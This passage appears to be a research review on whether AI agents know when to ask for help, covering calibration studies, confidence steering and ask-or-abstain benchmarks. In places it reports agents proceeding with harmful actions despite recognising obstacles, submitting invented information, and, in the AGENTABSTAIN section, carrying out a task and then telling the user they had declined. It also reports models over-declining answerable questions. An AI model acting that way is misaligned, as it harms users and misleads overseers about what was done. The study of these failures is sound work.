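Finding the best plan for many agents at once is impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added task. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if its agent had a person to itself, V_i. It then calculates the lowest cost of each pair of tasks if the two agents shared one person, V_ij. The difference is the price of sharing:

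price of sharing = V_ij − V_i − V_j

For example, suppose two agents cannot continue until the manager answers them, and the manager is free half the time. One agent loses 4 points per period of delay and the other loses 1. The less urgent agent goes second and waits an average of two extra periods, so it loses an average of 2 points from sharing the manager.

The policy estimates a group's future cost by adding the cost of each separate task and the cost assigned to each pair. In each period, it chooses the questions, searches and work that minimize the sum of immediate and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two facts are missing. When only the person can supply the missing facts, its total cost is at most twice the optimum.

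Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, and compared it with four alternatives.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent plans well but ignores the others | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
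| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The pairwise policy reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with the three simple rules, but by only 1.1% compared with agents that planned well separately. In small groups, most of the benefit therefore comes from weighing searches against questions properly, which each agent can do alone. Coordination helps more in larger groups. In simulations, it reduced costs by 2.3% compared with separate planning when there were four tasks, and by 12.1% when there were 48.

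The simple rules failed under different conditions. Always asking about the most urgent task was 6.3% worse than the optimum when the person was always free, but 60.1% worse when the person was free a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did poorly when the person was always free, because it delayed questions the person could have answered immediately.

A case study used agents running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it had not been told. A search returned six documents, such as drafts and outdated requirements, and these included the real limit only if the search succeeded. A scripted person answered questions. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost, or tied for it, in all four settings.

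The pairwise policy beat separate planning most clearly when the person was rarely free and searches carried a high penalty. Each search had a 1.5-point penalty but would save an agent at most about 1.1 points on average, because its chance of success was 24%. Agents that planned separately therefore never searched and asked all four of their questions. The pairwise policy also counted the benefit to other agents of leaving the person free, so its agents searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions on average. Its penalties were 11.2% lower on average, but each setting had only ten groups of tasks, so this figure depends heavily on when the person happened to be free.

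The case study provides little evidence of how well language models would make these choices themselves, because the policy determined when each agent searched, worked or asked. The agents only had to carry out the steps, and they made no errors. They recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the real limit.

### What the model leaves out

The calculations require known probabilities that a fact is in the records, that a search will find it and that the person is free. Wang and colleagues tested the pairwise policy with wrong probabilities on 144 of the four-task cases. It did worst when it underestimated how often the person was free. In that test, its cost was 0.74% above the optimum on average and 10.26% above in one case, and separate planning did slightly better.

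In the model, every answer and every successful search is also correct. In practice, the shop's agent might find an outdated policy on old customers, or the manager might answer in a hurry and get it wrong. Asking is more attractive when searches can return the wrong fact, and less attractive when people's answers are unreliable, as many were in Xu and colleagues' study.

Agents in the model never act on a guess either. They can identify which work doesn't depend on the missing fact, and they do only that work until they have the fact. Gulati and colleagues' agents instead carried on with the whole task until the information arrived. Guessing would sometimes be better, because the agent could easily redo the work if the guess was wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this option to the model.

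The model also assumes the agent already knows which fact it lacks. Like the methods for valuing questions, it can't help an agent that has thought of only one meaning.

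## Do language models know when they will fail, and does it guide what they do?

An agent has to estimate its chance of success before it can compare that chance with an ask threshold. The people in the reminder experiments chose according to how good they believed their memory was, and on average they underrated it. Language models also seem to act on their estimates of their own abilities, but those estimates are usually too high, which pushes the models towards acting alone.

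### Predicting success before, during and after the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Models that normally reason before answering weren't allowed to, because they could otherwise have solved each task before making a prediction. The models then attempted the tasks, and every one solved fewer than it had predicted. Most models' estimates were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable models weren't generally better at this, although more capable Claude models were less overconfident.

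Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents get better at predicting their own success as they work and learn more about a task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which involve fixing faults in real software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped them make this distinction, but then they slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than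 the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, they asked the same model that did the work to estimate the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished repair.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the repair |
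|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work and was high again once the model had a finished repair to look at. It dropped about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop didn't identify the failures. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on failures. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked. The difference may come from the instructions, since Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion in the work so far, whereas Barkan and colleagues interrupted the working agent to ask how it was doing.

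An agent that relied on such estimates would often fail to ask for help when it needed it. Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher. An agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would have gone ahead in all of those cases.

Estimates made before the work began were at least as good at separating successes from failures as those made after the repair. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, though these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking repair makes the model more confident. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After it saw a tidy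 repair, its estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed.

Answers to questions are usually more useful early in a task, so an agent seems to gain little by waiting for a better sense of its chances, though it may still have to wait for evidence. Chen and colleagues included some tasks with an obstacle that became visible only after the agent had started, and these had the lowest scores. Even after a search for better supporting software, the agent properly abandoned only 44% of such command-line tasks, compared with 65 to 97% of those where the obstacle was visible earlier. However, only nine tasks had a late obstacle.

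Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs before estimating whether a repair was correct, which reduced overconfidence in all three. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates improved calibration more, reducing the average gap between confidence and success to 1 point, compared with 30 points after the bug search. The correction would leave the AUROC at 0.58, however, so the estimates would still be nearly as unhelpful as those of Agent A, which gave 75% to every script. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more on failed repairs than on successful ones, but the differences could have been due to chance.

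Consulting other models wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

These repairs were difficult, which probably made the models look worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. An agent could therefore ask too little about the hard parts of a job and too much about the easy parts, and an average over the whole job could hide both errors.

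### Acting on the estimate

Overconfidence matters for asking only if it affects what a model does. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one, and a model that declined earned nothing. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Each task had a 50% chance of coming from a set of 271 that every model could solve, and otherwise came from a set of 193 that none could. On average, accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn $4.50 over the nine contracts.

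GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices as the results came in, and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do. Its estimates had been somewhat informative from the start, but this was of little use while it accepted nearly everything. For example, if a model can complete 65% of the contracts in the half it is surest about and 35% of the rest, it earns nothing by accepting them all, but an average of 30 cents per contract by accepting only the surer half.

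Every model was still overconfident at the end. Each predicted that it would succeed on more than half of the contracts, although it could complete only half of them.

Barkan and colleagues then looked at whether the poor choices came from the estimates or from the way the models used them. For each model, and for each amount of profit it might have made so far, they looked for a level of confidence above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These levels correctly reproduced nearly all of the decisions. They also reveal how a model weighs gains against losses, because at that level accepting and declining must be equally attractive:

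p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Let p be the confidence at which a model starts accepting, w its profit so far in dollars, and u(w) its utility from that profit. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives u(−1) = −p/(1 − p). If a model starts accepting at 50% confidence, losing a dollar lowers its utility as much as gaining one raises it. At 75%, the loss lowers it three times as much. For all the models, utility rose with profit, and losses had a larger effect than equal gains.

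The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the models' own estimates, but the models did badly because those estimates were too high. Participants in Ngai and Gilbert's reminder experiments behaved in much the same way, switching to reminders at about the offer where their own mistaken estimates implied they should.

"Rational" has a limited meaning here. The models' instructions were to maximise profit, which means accepting any contract with a better than 50% chance of success, but the models required better odds. This may have helped them if their estimates were inflated. If a model succeeds on only half of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, 80% is the right threshold for it to use. We can't tell from its choices whether it uses that threshold because it dislikes losses or because it has learned to discount its own confidence, just as we couldn't tell from people's choices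 about reminders whether they disliked effort or had a low opinion of their memory.

The models also wrote their estimate and then their decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" may accept only to be consistent with that number, so a match between estimate and decision doesn't prove that confidence caused the choice.

### Changing a model's confidence

Gilbert and colleagues changed how confident people were and found that this affected their use of reminders. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to a language model's confidence in the third of four phases. All four phases used factual questions with four possible answers.

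In the first phase, the models had to answer 1,000 questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its success rate on other questions. They also separately asked each model how likely its answer was to be right.

In the second phase, the models could decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It declined more often when its answer probability had been low in the first phase, and was equally likely to answer or decline when that probability had been about 77%. This probability predicted its choices much better than question difficulty or subject did, but left much of the variation unexplained.

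By declining so often, GPT-4o gave 23 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than in the first phase, but also 34 fewer right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The instructions encouraged caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

The third phase needed access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For each question, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average over 25 on which it wasn't. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the averages couldn't simply reflect whether its answers were right or wrong. They then added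 this difference to the model's activations on 500 new questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower the model's confidence.

Without intervention, the model declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to the change in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

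This is strong evidence that something inside the model causes it to answer or decline, but less clear evidence that the cause is an estimate of whether its answer is right. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the difference they extracted may include an inclination to decline as well as doubt about the answer.

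In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer if their confidence was above a set threshold and otherwise to choose to seek advice from an all-knowing model. GPT-4o sought advice more often as the threshold rose, but with the threshold at 46%, it still sought advice about half the time when its measured confidence was 80% and it should have answered. Gemma hardly responded to the same instruction until the researchers reworded it. A developer who tells an agent to ask whenever it is less than 70% sure therefore can't assume that the agent will actually use 70% as its threshold.

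### What stated confidence measures

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that they could later withdraw their answers. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Confidence taken from the models' answer probabilities predicted both about equally well.

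A simple cutoff could explain this. If a model withdrew every answer it had rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, however badly they predicted whether its answers were right. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their ratings that the answer probabilities could explain. What was left still predicted whether a model would withdraw its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49).

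Gemma 4, a later Google model, showed the same pattern in its activations. From the activations immediately after an answer, Kumaran could predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withdraw it, although the model had not yet seen the question about withdrawing. The best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66.

The two studies conflict only if "confidence" must mean a model's estimate that it is right. Both find that internal signals of confidence affect whether a model answers. In the four-phase study, stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even though it was worse than the answer probabilities at identifying errors. The later study offers a possible explanation. When a model says it is 90% sure, the figure may mainly reflect how ready it is to commit to its answer.

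This suggests that the models' decisions in the contract experiment may have matched their stated chances of success because both came from the same readiness to go ahead, not because the models based their decisions on those estimates. If so, an agent's stated confidence may predict whether it will go ahead better than it predicts whether it will succeed.

The evidence is less complete for models that reason before answering. Their stated confidence also predicted their choices better than it predicted correctness, but their answer probabilities are a poor measure of what they know. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did. Both studies also used questions that take one answer, and an agent's confidence in a long series of actions may work differently.

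### How readily models guess

Models also differ greatly in how often they answer when they don't know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models can refuse to answer. According to the firm's *All evaluations*, the main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. A separate hallucination rate gives wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right.

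In Artificial Analysis's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its rivals, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly, at 17%. If a model with this rate and another with a rate of 60% each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the first would give about 7 wrong answers on the other 40 and the second would give 24.

A low rate doesn't show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' later list of results was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The rate measures answering too readily, but it doesn't show how many of the refused questions a model could have answered correctly.

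The main score takes both into account, but it favours models that answer whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, one of the highest results, and answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 24% wrong and refused only 9%, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. This scoring has the same payoffs as Barkan and colleagues' contracts, where a failure did as much harm as a success did good. Someone who would lose more from a wrong answer than they would gain from a right one might prefer a model with a lower score that refuses more often.

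### Clinging to an answer and giving way

Many models give way too easily when contradicted. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both this tendency and overconfidence in the same models. The main experiments asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model that has since been overtaken, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. After answering, the model received advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with the answer, disagreed with it or contained no answer. The researchers hid the model's first answer from it in half of the trials and left it visible in the rest.

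The model changed its earlier answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. The model therefore kept its answer more often because the answer was presented as its own, not merely because an answer was visible.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same bias in six newer open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence. This probably wouldn't be enough for agents that write software, because in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, all the models were overconfident regardless of the repair's source. GPT-5.2-Codex was more confident in its own repairs than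 in another model's, but Gemini was more confident in GPT's repairs than in its own.

When the advice disagreed, Gemma gave it too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model's own answer is right becomes:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. In the trials with hidden answers, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, a fall that large would leave its confidence below 40% and make it switch answers. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, its confidence rose by about the right amount.

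With two possible answers, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched half the time at a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

A model should ignore an adviser that is right 50% of the time, because the advice is no better than a coin toss. But Gemma over-deferred, giving way to such an adviser half the time when it was 77% sure of its own answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to others, but they didn't test this.

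An agent can normally see what it has already said and done, so both tendencies affect it. In the experiment they partly cancelled out. When the advice disagreed with Gemma's answer, Gemma changed its mind in 39.2% of trials if it could see that answer and in 85.0% if it couldn't. When it could see the answer, its confidence after such advice was only slightly too high on average. But the two errors just happened to offset each other, and an agent whose user says nothing would only be overconfident.

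### Reconsidering whether a task is possible

Chen and colleagues studied what happens when someone asks an agent running GPT-5.5 to reconsider whether a task can be done, but doesn't suggest a different answer.

In simulated customer service for a shop, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments after one neutral challenge and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. The challenge did much more good than harm, unlike the contradictions Gemma received. It contained no opposing answer to adopt, and the agent could recheck the evidence before replying.

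The result was less encouraging on command-line tasks that couldn't be completed, where the challenge never led the agent to correctly abandon a task it had failed to abandon before. Of the tasks it had already abandoned, 86.9% met the full standard, which included giving the right reason, after the challenge. The agent didn't necessarily change its mind on the other 13.1%, because the standard before the challenge was looser. The challenge also led the agent to give up on a few tasks it could have completed (2 of 86 on the command line and 12 of 347 in the shop).

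Chen and colleagues also asked the agent, outside the tasks themselves, how likely each task was to be possible. On the command line its estimates were good (AUROC 0.89), but in a separate test it had properly abandoned fewer than half of the impossible tasks. In the shop, the researchers compared two versions of the software around the model. The agent's estimates were about equally good with both (AUROCs 0.86 and 0.83), but it completed 28% of the possible tasks with one version and 59% with the other. The version with the lower completion rate came from a search that had rewarded the agent only for abandoning impossible tasks.

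## Do current agents ask when they should?

Overconfidence should make agents ask too rarely. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving agents tasks that lack something they need. In these tests, all from 2026, agents missed many of the gaps. The newest models do much better on the one test that has results for them.

### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) presents a set of 300 tasks. Half are software repairs adapted from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD and require the agent to answer a question by writing a database query. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task and kept the answers where the agent couldn't find them.

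In 42% of these gaps, a value is missing, such as how short a stop must be to count in a question about the number of "quick pit stops." In another 36%, the wording has several possible meanings, as with "the Middle East," which can cover different sets of countries. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics about northern California names schools in the south.

Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. They excluded standard settings, such as three retries, because an experienced programmer would guess them. Models that couldn't ask had to fail at least 95% of the tasks, and at least one model had to solve close to 90% when given all the answers. An agent therefore has to ask about every gap to finish a task.

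An agent has to start work before it can see most of the gaps in its task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but just 11% when it had only the task description. Gulati and colleagues found that answers are usually worth most near the start of a task, but an agent can't ask then about gaps it hasn't found yet.

The agent asks by sending a question to a tool called ask_human. An older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles the question instead of a human, comparing it with a list of the task's gaps. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve at most one gap.

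### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. In the researchers' example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% (4/50), so its Ask-F1 is 14.5% (2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88). The table compares this agent with three other possible agents on the same task.

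| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only the agent that asked ten questions can finish the task, but two of the others have a higher Ask-F1. The measure also doesn't account for the stakes. If each question deducts 2 points, the ten-question agent lost 10 points on its five irrelevant questions. That loss is small for completing a task worth 200 points but far too large for one worth 5. Ask-F1 therefore makes sense only alongside the share of tasks an agent completes.

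### What the agents missed

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
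| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| **Software repairs** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The drop in tasks solved overstates how bad the agents were at asking, because missing a single gap fails the whole task. Suppose an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps. It will resolve all four in only 14% of attempts, and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to the 39.3% of database tasks that Claude solved, so missed gaps alone could account for most of its drop.

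An agent can ask many questions without asking useful ones. Claude asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task and 4.5 per database task, more than the average number of gaps in either. On the software tasks, only about a quarter of its questions were relevant, and it resolved about a third of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents repairing software fill gaps with common engineering practice, so they don't notice that information is missing. Database tasks are more likely to depend on an organisation's own definitions, and a missing definition is easier to notice.

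The researchers also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures and found a different pattern in each family of models. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 usually acted on a false belief without detecting that information was missing. For example, GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column that, according to its own reference material, did not exist. Giving these models a way to ask made little difference because they seldom detected a need for it.

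Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice that it was stuck, but often submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report that it did this in 9 of the 20 database failures (45%) where it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and comes from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 8 out of 20. Still, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which often identified an obstacle without properly abandoning the task.

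Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two-thirds of them didn't address any of the missing information. In terms borrowed from research on how people judge their own memory, the GPT models mainly had a problem with monitoring (recognizing what they didn't know), while Claude's problem was partly one of control (acting on that recognition). Gemini detected that something was missing but didn't work out what.

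Agents can phrase useful questions. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed information from short programming problems and had agents converse with a simulated user. Over the whole conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing technical requirements and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%. These 2025 models are older than any that Trinh and colleagues tested, but the conversation made asking questions the obvious thing to do, whereas an agent in the middle of a repair has to notice for itself that it should stop.

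### Newer models

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks later models on the same set of tasks. These were some of the scores on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

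The ranking's scores are unlabeled, but they appear to be the percentage of tasks solved when the agent had to ask. GPT-5.4's score, for example, is close to the 9% of all tasks it solved in the original study and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. Some older models score higher in the ranking than they did in the original study, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks. The ranking's scores are therefore comparable only with each other.

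In the ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6. Better programming skill can't explain most of the difference, because Opus 4.6 already solved about 80% of the tasks when it had full information. No one can reliably solve the tasks without asking, so newer models must be noticing more of the missing information, making better use of the answers, or both.

The newest models may also be asking many more questions. Scale Labs gives no Ask-F1 for them, so their higher scores don't show that they waste less of a person's time. The scores could also be inflated, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and developers could have trained models on them or on similar ones. Not every new model has improved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, slightly below Opus 4.6.

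Missing information still appears to hold back strong models. As of October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on an updated version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete. The same model scored 57.0 on HiL-Bench. The two tests differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, but those differences probably don't account for the 42-point gap.

### Telling when to stop from when to go ahead

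Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so it can't show whether an agent goes ahead when nothing is missing. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to go ahead and when not to, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with one of them. In one example, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

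The changes fall into eight kinds, including a missing detail, conflicting instructions, a broken tool and an action with unexpectedly serious consequences. In the changed version, the agent should abstain, either by refusing to act or by asking the user a question. An agent that always acts gets only the original tasks right, and one that always refuses gets only the changed tasks right, so neither gets both tasks in any pair right.

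Across 17 models, agents chose correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and in 59.1% of those where they shouldn't have.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

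Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got almost the same share of pairs right, although Gemini leaned towards acting and Claude was the only model that did better when it should abstain than when it should act. A test with only one kind of task would have ranked one of them well above the other.

When a model completed the original task in a pair, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the changed one. Models got 67% of pairs right when the change removed a tool they needed, but only 28% when it made two sources of information conflict. A missing tool is hard to overlook, whereas an agent can pick one of two conflicting sources and carry on. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the evidence and went ahead anyway.

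Some agents stopped too late to prevent harm. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained, it went ahead with the task and then told the user it had declined. A user who believed this would have no reason to check for damage.

Liu and colleagues count refusals and questions equally. If a user forgets to give a date, an agent that refuses to book anything scores the same as one that asks for the date, though the question is much more useful. The 59.1% measures how often agents did either, and the share that asked a good question could be much lower. The agents also ran each task only once. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the models that now lead HiL-Bench.

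### More at stake but no more questions

An agent should ask more often when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues, whose agents picked a plausible object when the instruction was vague, also tested whether agents do this. In July 2026, they reported results for 2,208 instructions about maintaining software systems. They separately varied how clearly the instruction described the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do.

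Agents asked more often as the object became less certain, but they hardly reacted to the possible damage. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 42.0% of runs on a contained system and 47.1% of runs on a shared or live one. Across all five combinations of model and software, agents acted in 65.5% of low-damage runs and 64.0% of high-damage runs.

Haiku's rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the description of the action became vaguer, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can identify a specific question. If an instruction refers to "the old one" and there are three old code branches, the agent can ask which one the user means. A very vague instruction suggests no particular question, and a dangerous instruction may already include all the facts.

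That explanation works for clarification, but an agent can request approval without missing any facts. Greater danger rarely led these agents to do so. The test had only two levels of damage and used small or inexpensive models, so stronger cues or stronger models might give a different result. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, which correctly abstained in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report.

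### The software around the model

A model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, carries out its actions and may let it question the user. Ji and colleagues ran Codex-5.1-mini in two harnesses. It asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an open alternative. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it, but they didn't test this by adding or removing the tool.

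More questions did not mean fewer harmful actions.

| What Codex-5.1-mini did | In Codex | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user a question | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Stopped after a plan, report or trial run | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Acted on the wrong object or went too far | 32.6% | 32.2% |

The harness that produced three times as many questions had fewer correct actions and fewer silent stops, but just as many violations. The extra questions therefore seem to have come mostly where the agent would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped, rather than where it would have committed a violation. They may still have been worthwhile. Nobody answered them, so the study couldn't count the tasks that answers would have rescued.

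*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger comparison that paired each of five models with each of four harnesses. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each of the 48 tasks had one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Three runs of every combination made 20,160 runs in total.

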